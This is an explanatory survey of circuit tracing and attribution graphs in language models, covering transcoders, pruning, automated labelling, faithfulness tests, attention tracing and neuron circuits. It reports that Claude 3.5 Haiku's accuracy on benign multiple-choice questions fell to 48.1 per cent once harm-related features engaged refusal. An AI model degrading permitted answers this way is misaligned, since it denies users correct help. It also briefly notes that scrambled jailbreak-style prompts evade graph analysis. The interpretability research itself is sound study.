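The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features, weighted by the node's influence. In the toy graph, the shares are 1 for the logit, 1 for F1 and 0.8 for F2. Weighted by the nodes' influence (1, 0.85 and 0.75), they average about 0.94. Completeness gives partial credit for a node whose inputs are mostly explained, while the replacement score counts only influence that goes all the way back to the prompt.

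Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer research model completes with "telephone". They used a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders with 10 million features each.

| | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The replacement scores are far apart even though the completeness scores are almost equal. Path length probably explains most of the gap, since each step back toward the prompt loses some influence to error nodes. If each step keeps the share given by the completeness score, and paths are as long as they were for the capital-cities analogy (2.3 and 3.7 steps), then 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 of the influence would reach the tokens with the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 with per-layer transcoders. Those figures are close to the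 actual replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

The CLT also scored better on average over a test set of 260 prompts. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change to the method, and adding features helped less and less. Even so, a replacement score of 0.61 means that 39 per cent of the influence on "telephone" starts at error nodes, which the graph does not explain.

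### Pruning

Around a hundred features are active at each token position, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and then the edges that matter least for the output. By default, Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they account for 80 per cent of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keep the top edges until they account for 98 per cent of the total score. In the toy graph, the edge from the error node to F2 scores 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, the lowest of the five. An edge threshold of 90 per cent would remove only that edge.

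With these settings a graph typically loses about nine tenths of its nodes and keeps roughly one edge in 500. Some of the explanation goes with them. To measure how much, the researchers count every removed node as an error and recompute the scores. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", they got:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
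|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers its completeness by 0.17. The researchers chose the default threshold by hand and call it arbitrary. Two people who study the same prompt with different thresholds may therefore get graphs that differ considerably in detail.

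### Supernodes and labels

In their first full example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The organisation is made up, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym.

The pruned graph has three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, it only matters that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers combined them into one supernode, a group of nodes that they treat as a unit. They generally group features that promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by decoder vectors or connections, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

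To label a feature, the researchers look at the texts that activate it most, the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph. Features in early and late layers are the easiest to label, because early ones tend to respond to specific words and late ones tend to promote specific next tokens. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work. The researchers sometimes started from labels that a language model had written, but generally found human labels more reliable.

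Human labels can be wrong too. In a study of addition, the researchers labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They made this mistake because the texts they read showed what came next, and they discovered it only because they could check the feature on every pair of numbers up to 99. A concept like refusal has no complete list of cases to check.

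Grouping features into supernodes makes the graph for the acronym fairly simple. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying that word's first letter in the right position. These activate "say DAG" features, partly through an intermediate "say DA_" supernode, and the "say DAG" features lead to the output. Each word's features also have a direct edge to the output through attention heads. Other features represent being inside an acronym, or inside one that already starts with N.

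"National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. If they are right, the graph shows how the letters D, A and G reached the output, but not how the model selected the words to take them from.

### Testing the explanation on the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the next step is to check its predicted effects by changing features in the original model. For the acronym, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied every feature in one supernode by −1 and measured the other supernodes. Setting features to zero had often been too weak to change the model's answer, perhaps because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

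CLT features complicate the intervention because they write to many layers. Adding a feature's output at every layer during a run could count its effect twice. A change at layer 2 may already alter what the model computes at layer 3, and the researcher would then add the feature's layer 3 output on top. To avoid this, the researchers used constrained patching. They calculated the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, held them fixed, and let the model compute only the later layers. They also kept the attention patterns from the unmodified run.

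Suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for saying its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features, as the graph predicts. Suppressing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output at −1 but a visible effect at −5. The "say _A" supernode contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six.

A drop in "say D_" after suppressing "Digital" is weak evidence for the edge between them. With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next one follows from nearly the same arithmetic as the edge, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm it. Changes in the features further along and in the final answer are a stronger test. For each supernode, the researchers also chose the range of layers that lowered the answer's score the most, which makes a positive result more likely.

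### The circuit-tracer library and Neuronpedia

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open library that carries out these steps. Earlier open-source work of this kind covered models with at most 2 billion parameters, and users had to prepare a dataset and a measure of performance. The library lets users start from a single prompt, and the paper reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Users can also trace the difference between two logits, for instance to find out why a model ranked "Rome" above "Paris".

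To save memory, the library keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk and loads them as needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B, and up to 40 for larger models. Google Colab offers a free GPU that can handle Gemma 2 2B.

Hanna and Ameisen report that computing a graph takes from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. They computed incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. Long prompts are harder to trace, because the number of active features grows with prompt length and the table of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes.

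The library's viewer displays the whole graph next to the selected node's strongest connections and the texts that activate it. Users can pin nodes, group them into supernodes and write labels. According to the *circuit-tracer* documentation, the default pruning thresholds are the same 80 and 98 per cent that Ameisen and colleagues used.

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can generate a graph in the browser without programming. Decode Research, the group behind the site, built this feature with Anthropic and its fellows. As of late 2025, it supported Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, and users could share their graphs, see labels written by a language model and run interventions. Neuronpedia (2026) later added graphs that use the OpenMOSS group's replacement model and trace how attention patterns form.

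### Automating the labels

Reading the graph takes most of the time. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours per prompt. At that rate, a study of 1,000 prompts would take a year of full-time work. Two projects from 2026 try to automate the grouping and labelling. Both use a question that earlier researchers had traced by hand, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the hand-made graphs, the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

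In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B as units, though their method also accepts transcoder features. They argue that the usual evidence for a unit's label is too local, because it covers only the text where the unit is active and the tokens it promotes directly. In their tests, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. They instead give each unit an attribution profile, which records how much of its activation comes from each prompt token and how much it adds to each candidate answer.

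ADAG groups units whose profiles are similar across many prompts. For each pair, it computes one similarity for the inputs and one for the outputs, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0, an ordinary average would be 0.45, but the harmonic mean is 0. This stops the method from grouping units that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. With 64 groups, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the pairs in the same group had completely opposite effects on the output. With three standard clustering methods, the figure was between 10 and 23 per cent. Researchers still have to choose the number of groups by hand.

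A language model then writes labels for each group. To score a label, a second model uses it to predict the group's profile, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Arora and colleagues compared the automatic labels with those of a human expert on eight supernodes that researchers had put together by hand:

| What the label describes | Human expert | Language model |
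|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Effects on the output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because it wrote 20 candidates for each label and the researchers kept the one with the best score. The comparison is also small, with only one expert and one circuit. A language model did the scoring, and a label that helps it make predictions may not be the clearest to a human reader.

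ADAG also recovered the main steps of the Dallas circuit without human labels. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Setting a group for capital cities to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 per cent. Most of the other groups had little effect on their own.

Birardi and Paulo classified features with fixed rules instead of clustering, using a CLT for Gemma 2 2B. A language model writes four or five short "probe prompts" about the concepts in the original prompt, and the method records where each feature is most active in each one. One feature in the Dallas graph peaked on the word "is", so it might have detected that word. On the probe prompts it peaked on "is", "the" or "as", but always just before "capital", so the rules classed it as a feature for saying "capital".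 Researchers can trace each decision to a specific rule and change the rule if they disagree.

For the Dallas prompt, the method grouped 458 features into eight supernodes, with a replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83. A graph that people annotated on Neuronpedia scored 0.30 and 0.70, but it used only 21 features. Including more features tends to raise both scores, so these results do not show that the automatic groups are better.

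Interventions are a fairer test. Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another by suppressing the original item's supernodes and amplifying another item's. In one case, they gave the model a prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne, suppressed the Indiana features and amplified the Minnesota ones. The model's prediction changed from "Indianapolis" to the beginning of "St. Paul". As a control, they repeated each swap with the same number of random features from the same layers.

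| Type of question | Pairs | Successful swaps | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For each pair, the researchers tried several combinations of supernodes and searched for a suitable strength, and the success rates count a pair if any setting worked. They also searched for strengths with the random features, so the search alone cannot explain the gap of 72 percentage points on state capitals. Choosing features by influence alone also did poorly, with successful swaps on 4.2 per cent of the same pairs. The labels therefore seem to pick out features that matter for the specific answer.

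For the Dallas graph, the researchers also compared their automatic supernodes with the human ones. They tried to change the model's answer from the capital of each of the other 49 states to Austin, and succeeded for 40 states with the automatic supernodes and 38 with the human ones. Nobody had annotated the other states' graphs by hand, so both tests used automatic supernodes for those states.

It is unclear why the method did so much worse on founders and painters. The cause could be the grouping, the graphs, or the CLT. The researchers tested only one model, on English questions that need two steps of factual recall. The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words, which does not carry over well to French.

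## How far an attribution graph matches the real model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model exactly, but researchers compute it to learn about the original model. Suppose the graph for "The Colosseum is in" runs from a Roman landmarks feature to a "say Rome" feature. To conclude that the original model found its answer this way, a researcher has to assume four things:

1. The transcoder reproduces the model's activations.
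2. It does so by the model's own mechanism.
3. Nothing that the graph leaves out matters for this answer.
4. The labels correctly describe what the features do.

### Reconstruction errors

Attribution graphs contain error nodes because no transcoder reproduces the model's activations completely. This is partly because transcoders have too few features. Even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features probably doesn't have a feature for every concept that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents.

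How much this matters depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing malware in a prompt with scrambled letters and random capitals. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. The prompt was very unlike the text that CLTs usually learn from. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use similarly unusual text, so graphs may be least informative on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

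The match can be much closer on a narrow set of ordinary prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced how Qwen 3 models manage an assistant's memory of past conversations. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7 per cent of the time. The study also set ten prominent circuit features to zero on held-out prompts and compared the effect with that of zeroing random active features from the same layers. The two effects on the probability of the model's answer differed by 26 percentage points when it had to decide whether to change a stored fact. The difference was about 1 point or less, indistinguishable from zero, when it had to extract facts from a conversation or answer a question from memory.

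A replacement model can reproduce the output almost perfectly even when the features that stand out in its graphs have no measurable effect. But the researchers may have removed too few features to detect an effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the difference for extracting facts grew from 22 to 36 points when they removed 100 features instead of ten.

### Same output, different mechanism

Mechanistic faithfulness is how far the replacement model responds to interventions as the original does. Even perfect reconstruction would not establish it. Ameisen and colleagues note that a CLT with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function, and so make large errors on other inputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which produce the same list by different steps.

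A transcoder can match a network's output while computing it differently. Suppose a network takes three numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately, and the input (1, 1, 1) appears often in the training data. The transcoder could use one feature for each number, or it could learn a single feature that recognises the whole pattern and writes (1, 1, 1). Both have zero error on this input, but the single feature has a lower sparsity penalty. The difference shows only when the input changes. If the second number drops to 0.5, the original network lowers only the second output, while the single feature lowers all three or switches off.

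CLTs can also misrepresent the model's computation because their features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested them on a small network of true-or-false operations whose mechanism was known. The CLTs could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers.

A toy model with four binary inputs shows why training would favour this. One layer computes whether A and B differ and whether C and D differ, and the next layer combines the two results. A CLT can learn one early feature for each of the 16 possible inputs and have it write both the intermediate results and the final answer. Only one feature is then active at a time and the reconstruction is perfect, but the graph no longer contains the intermediate step. Larger models have far too many possible inputs for a CLT to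 memorise them all, but it could still memorise common ones, so the short paths that make CLT graphs easy to read may be partly an artefact.

Other methods that aim for small circuits face a similar problem. Drori replicated OpenAI's work on transformers in which most weights are zero. Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that the small circuits extracted from these transformers do not match the models' true computations.

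### Perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness in two ways. For pairs of features, they compared the influence score in the graph with the effect on the later feature when they ablated the earlier one in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also found that influence scores predicted the effect of ablating a feature on the model's output much better than direct edges or the feature's activation alone. The graph is fairly good at identifying the features that matter most, but we cannot tell from the 0.72 whether it gets the size of their effects right, because a rank correlation measures only order.

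The other test compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. The researchers made the same change in both and measured how the activations shifted in later layers. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the sizes of the shifts. If these averages are typical, most of the error at that layer comes from the direction of the shift and little from its size.

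The errors compound over later layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the size can end up completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling factors cause the errors in size. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream vector longer also changes the factor by which the model rescales it, which limits the effect. The local replacement model lacks this correction because its factors are fixed.

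Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and worse on size, even though they reconstruct activations more accurately. This is direct evidence that a CLT can be more accurate at reconstruction but less faithful to the model. Claims about two features a few layers apart therefore have much better support than claims about long chains, and training a larger CLT will not necessarily make the long chains more reliable.

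Interventions on individual circuits are less demanding than these tests because they usually change a whole supernode and check only whether other supernodes become more or less active. Ideally, a graph would predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature, but current graphs are far from that.

### A circuit known beforehand

Several groups have written their own code for attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia reports that they reproduced many of the original findings. Those findings are therefore less likely to come from a programming error or a quirk of one model. They could still reflect a bias in the transcoders, which every group used. A better check is to trace a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means.

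Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies circuit tracing to a mechanism that other researchers had already studied. The model has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones. Dunefsky and colleagues also studied this circuit, using per-layer transcoders. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with about 590,000 features, which reached 59 per cent token accuracy, and computed a graph for the 1711 prompt.

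The graph matched the earlier work on where the computation happens. Many features led from the "11" to the last position, especially in the later layers. The feature with the strongest effect on "18" was active on the later years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. Goodfire also found features for odd and even numbers, which it had not expected.

The researchers then ran about a hundred prompts with different starting years and calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered each possible answer. By this measure, the features looked less like the neurons. The strongest feature favoured years above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14 and promoted answers from about 10 to 30.

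The CLT may have split a general comparison into many narrow rules, each of which works for part of the range. But Goodfire also selected its features from a single prompt, and features picked for 1711 are likely to suit years near 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien chose their units by pooling many prompts. The replication is good evidence that graphs find relevant features in the right places, but much weaker evidence that the features carry out the comparison as GPT-2 does.

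### Missing attention

The graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, but for some prompts they are the main thing to explain. One prompt mentions a favourite aunt called Sally, and its next sentence breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, "Sally" features at the earlier mention have direct edges to the answer. This is correct but nearly useless, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Elhage and colleagues had already explained how two-layer models do this with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and copy it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the newer method is a step backwards on this prompt.

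The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same gap. The prompt asks when the Second World War ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces Haiku's answer, "B", to the letter B in the list of options, but it does not show how attention picked out the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that attention plays this kind of role on a wide variety of prompts.

In Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, the researchers fill this gap by breaking down the attention scores. Before the softmax, a head's score for a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. If we write each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

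$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here feature $i$ is active at the query position and feature $j$ at the key position, $a$ is a feature's strength, and $v$ is its direction. QK tracing uses the largest terms to find which pairs of features made the head attend where it did.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge in the graph. With transcoders, the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But these edges pass through the original MLPs, so they are no longer linear, and their weights may hold only for the prompt being studied.

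On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads to get this effect, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the remaining attention patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads.

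For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to another option changed Haiku's answer.

Sometimes a model's answer depends on which attention heads connect the features. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both attribution graphs, fairly generic features on "banana" led to the answer, and these features didn't explain why the answers differed. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads carried the edge when the colour fitted and another set when it didn't. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

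QK tracing also works on larger sets of prompts. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers gave Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. It answered all correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when they added a statement that the user meant to do harm. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 per cent. A graph with frozen attention would have left out this interaction.

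Token positions compete for a head's attention, so a head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. Researchers still have to search for such effects by hand. Gemma, Llama and Qwen also use rotary position embeddings, which change the score according to the distance between two tokens, so the formula needs an extra step. In the World War question, error nodes hid how the "correct answer" features arose.

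### Sparse attention for open-weight models

Attention layers can be replaced as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Lorsa, a sparse substitute for an attention layer that breaks it into simpler, easier-to-interpret units. Lorsa addresses attention superposition, the idea that a model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads. The researchers combined it with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered the induction circuit, though the model was too limited to show much else.

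The OpenMOSS group's replacement model for Qwen 3 1.7B also uses Lorsa. Lin and colleagues describe its graphs on Neuronpedia, which have a separate node type for attention. Selecting one of these nodes shows the pairs of query and key features that made it attend from one position to another, so outside researchers can now ask the "Aunt Sally" question about an open-weight model.

However, Lorsa is a trained substitute, like a transcoder, so it may also be unfaithful to the real model. Kamath and colleagues tried other sparse replacements for attention, but errors built up in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graph, so they chose SAEs instead.

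Researchers have also tried to simplify or analyse the original attention directly:

- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continued GPT-2's training to make its attention sparse. To account for 90 per cent of the attribution in ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. The graphs then describe the retrained model, which may not work in the same way as the original.
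- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looked for small groups of directions that queries and keys use to match concepts, such as semantic categories, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. It also measured how much each group added to the attention scores.
- In November, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, described replacing GPT-2's queries and keys, values, and MLPs with separate sets of transcoders.

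### Suppressed features

An attribution graph has no nodes for inactive features, but a model may give an answer because some feature was *not* active. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, and the graph omits this. The same applies when Haiku makes up an answer when it should have declined to give one.

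Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by comparing pairs of prompts. They used one prompt about Michael Jordan and one about "Michael Batkin", an invented person, and looked at every feature active on at least one of them. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so the researchers can easily spot them and add them to the Jordan graph.

Contrastive pairs work well if someone already suspects what might have been suppressed. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from. The researchers suggest looking for features that become active after a single ablation, which would not require a prior suspicion but would take many more runs.

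### Labels

A wrong label makes the explanation wrong even if the graph is right. The texts that activate a feature can be misleading about what it does. Judging by these texts, Goodfire's strongest feature seemed to represent "a later year", but that does not match its direct effect on the answers. Goodfire suggests that the texts reflect the feature working together with others, whereas the direct-effect calculation isolated the feature's own contribution.

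The same thing happens with neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output, whether the text calls for the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when the neuron is active did not mention "John".

Labels are also usually too coarse. To explain why the 18-layer research model associates Michael Jordan with basketball, Ameisen and colleagues grouped features active on his name into a supernode. One of these features is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Including it is reasonable for this prompt, but the supernode's label would poorly describe what the feature does on other prompts. Interventions can confirm that a group of features affects the answer as predicted, but a somewhat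 different label might have led to the same prediction.

### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so the graph for "The Colosseum is in" does not show whether the model uses the same circuit for the Louvre. To find out, a researcher can trace many prompts and compare the graphs, or look for connections that hold for every prompt.

Transcoders seem well suited to the second option, since the dot products between their features are the same on every prompt. These global weights could in principle give a wiring diagram of the replacement model. This works quite well for arithmetic. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most of the connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connected to features for answers ending in 5.

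Outside such a narrow domain, interference weights are a problem. These are connections that do nothing useful or even harm the model's predictions. Superposition produces them by making the directions of unrelated features overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, on which most of the features that could interfere are inactive.

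Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by multiplying each global weight $V_{ij}$, from feature $i$ to feature $j$, by a measure of how often and how strongly the two are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

If two features are never active together, the formula gives their connection a weight of zero. For a "say a game name" feature, this removed many unrelated connections and left mostly sensible ones. But it also removes real inhibition, because a feature that always switches another one off is never active alongside it.

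*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) examines interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The paper rewrites the transformer as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", the token "IN" has its largest direct connection to the output "utions". That output never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever the connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still gets the word right because other connections outweigh this one.

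The researchers measured each connection's effectiveness (how much it changes the output probabilities) and helpfulness (how much the model's loss rises without it). The largest connections were often neither effective nor helpful. The large majority of the most effective connections were helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

| Connections removed, least effective first | Increase in loss (nats) |
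|---|---|
| 70% | about 0.01 |
| 85% | under 0.1 |

The model's loss at the end of training was about 3.33, so these increases are small. But removing 85 per cent of the connections still leaves about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the model. Removing 99 per cent would bring the number of connections close to the number of parameters, but the model then performs much worse. A better filter is unlikely to help much, because nearly half of the connections in a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues think it is more promising to look for different units that need fewer connections, for instance by grouping tokens by language or part of speech.

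## Whether learned features are needed, or the model's own neurons suffice

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, leave an error in every graph, and may not compute their outputs the way the model does. MLP neurons have none of these drawbacks because they are the units the model computes with. Most researchers gave up on neurons because they seemed impossible to interpret. In 2026 several groups argued that this was a mistake, at least for recent open-weight models.

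### The case for learned features

The theoretical argument for learned features is superposition. If a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, one neuron's activation is weak evidence of which concept is present, but a transcoder can be wide enough to have a feature for each concept.

Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues also found that learned features score higher than neurons on automated measures of interpretability, and that transcoder features score higher than those of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) recount in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*.

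In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues also tested neurons, keeping only those whose activation passed a threshold. These did worse than transcoders both at reconstructing the MLP outputs and at reproducing the model's predictions. This comparison was the most direct evidence that circuit tracing needs learned features, because it used the same kind of replacement model. But a threshold puts neurons at a disadvantage, because most of them are slightly active on every token and the many small contributions it removes can add up.

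### Circuits built from neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that the 2025 study skipped a simpler test: leaving all the neurons in place and tracing attribution through them. They also argue that many other studies made the wrong comparison, because they compared SAE features with the MLP layer's output values instead of its neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the down projection matrix $W_2$ combines each MLP layer's 14,336 neurons into 4,096 output values. Unlike the neurons, these output values are not natural axes, so there is no particular reason for training to align concepts with them.

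Arora and colleagues also changed how they scored each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another. It averages the gradient of the output score along the way and multiplies this average by the total change in activation. The result can be noisy in deep models, and each step requires a backward pass.

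RelP, a rule for computing gradients that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested on GPT-2, needs only one backward pass. It treats attention patterns and rescaling factors as constants, as circuit tracing does, and also freezes the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function. A gated neuron is then a product of two values, and RelP halves the gradient to each of them. Suppose the values are 2 and 3, so the neuron's activation is 6. Multiplying each value by its ordinary gradient gives 6 both times, for a total of 12, which is twice the activation. With the halved gradients, each product is 3, and the total equals the activation.

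The test was subject-verb agreement. The model should give "are" a higher logit than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts to find the most important neurons and 40 other pairs to test those neurons. The score $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

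They judged each circuit $C$ by two numbers:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average score of the whole model. For $m(C)$, the researchers set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation. For $m(\bar C)$, they set the units in the circuit to their averages instead, and for $m(\varnothing)$, all units. Suppose the whole model's logit for the correct verb is 4 higher than for the incorrect one, and the difference is 0 when every unit is at its average. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If ablating the circuit leaves a difference of 0.2, its completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so low completeness is good here, unlike the completeness score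 of an attribution graph.

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output values, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers ran the final tests on the original model and let the SAE circuits include error terms as nodes, so the comparison did not disadvantage SAEs in that respect.

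The paired prompts make the task easier, because the difference between them isolates what the circuit has to explain. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the search without the second prompt of each pair. With integrated gradients, neurons still gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives, and with RelP the neuron circuits were smaller still. The researchers also used neurons to trace how the model answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found groups of neurons for much the same steps as in the original study.

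Even starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 connections (edges) to pass 80 per cent faithfulness. That graph is too large for a person to read, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even the list of neurons in a reasonably full circuit is too long to interpret easily. They developed ADAG, an automatic grouping method, to address this. Another limitation is that the agreement test compared neurons with SAEs, not with the transcoders that circuit tracing uses.

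### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to see how many of the learned features were copies of neurons.

A gated neuron's activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are readings of the residual stream along two different directions. When the activation is strong, $g$ is almost always large and positive, so the activation has the same sign as $u$. The neuron therefore responds to two different patterns, roughly the sum of the two directions and their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each sign as a separate unit. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if the directions it reads and writes both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one such unit.

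Neuron features are a minority in every transcoder but are active far more often than the rest. The figures below are for Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with 262,000 features each, at a layer two thirds of the way through the model:

| Model | Neuron features, share of all features | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
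| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

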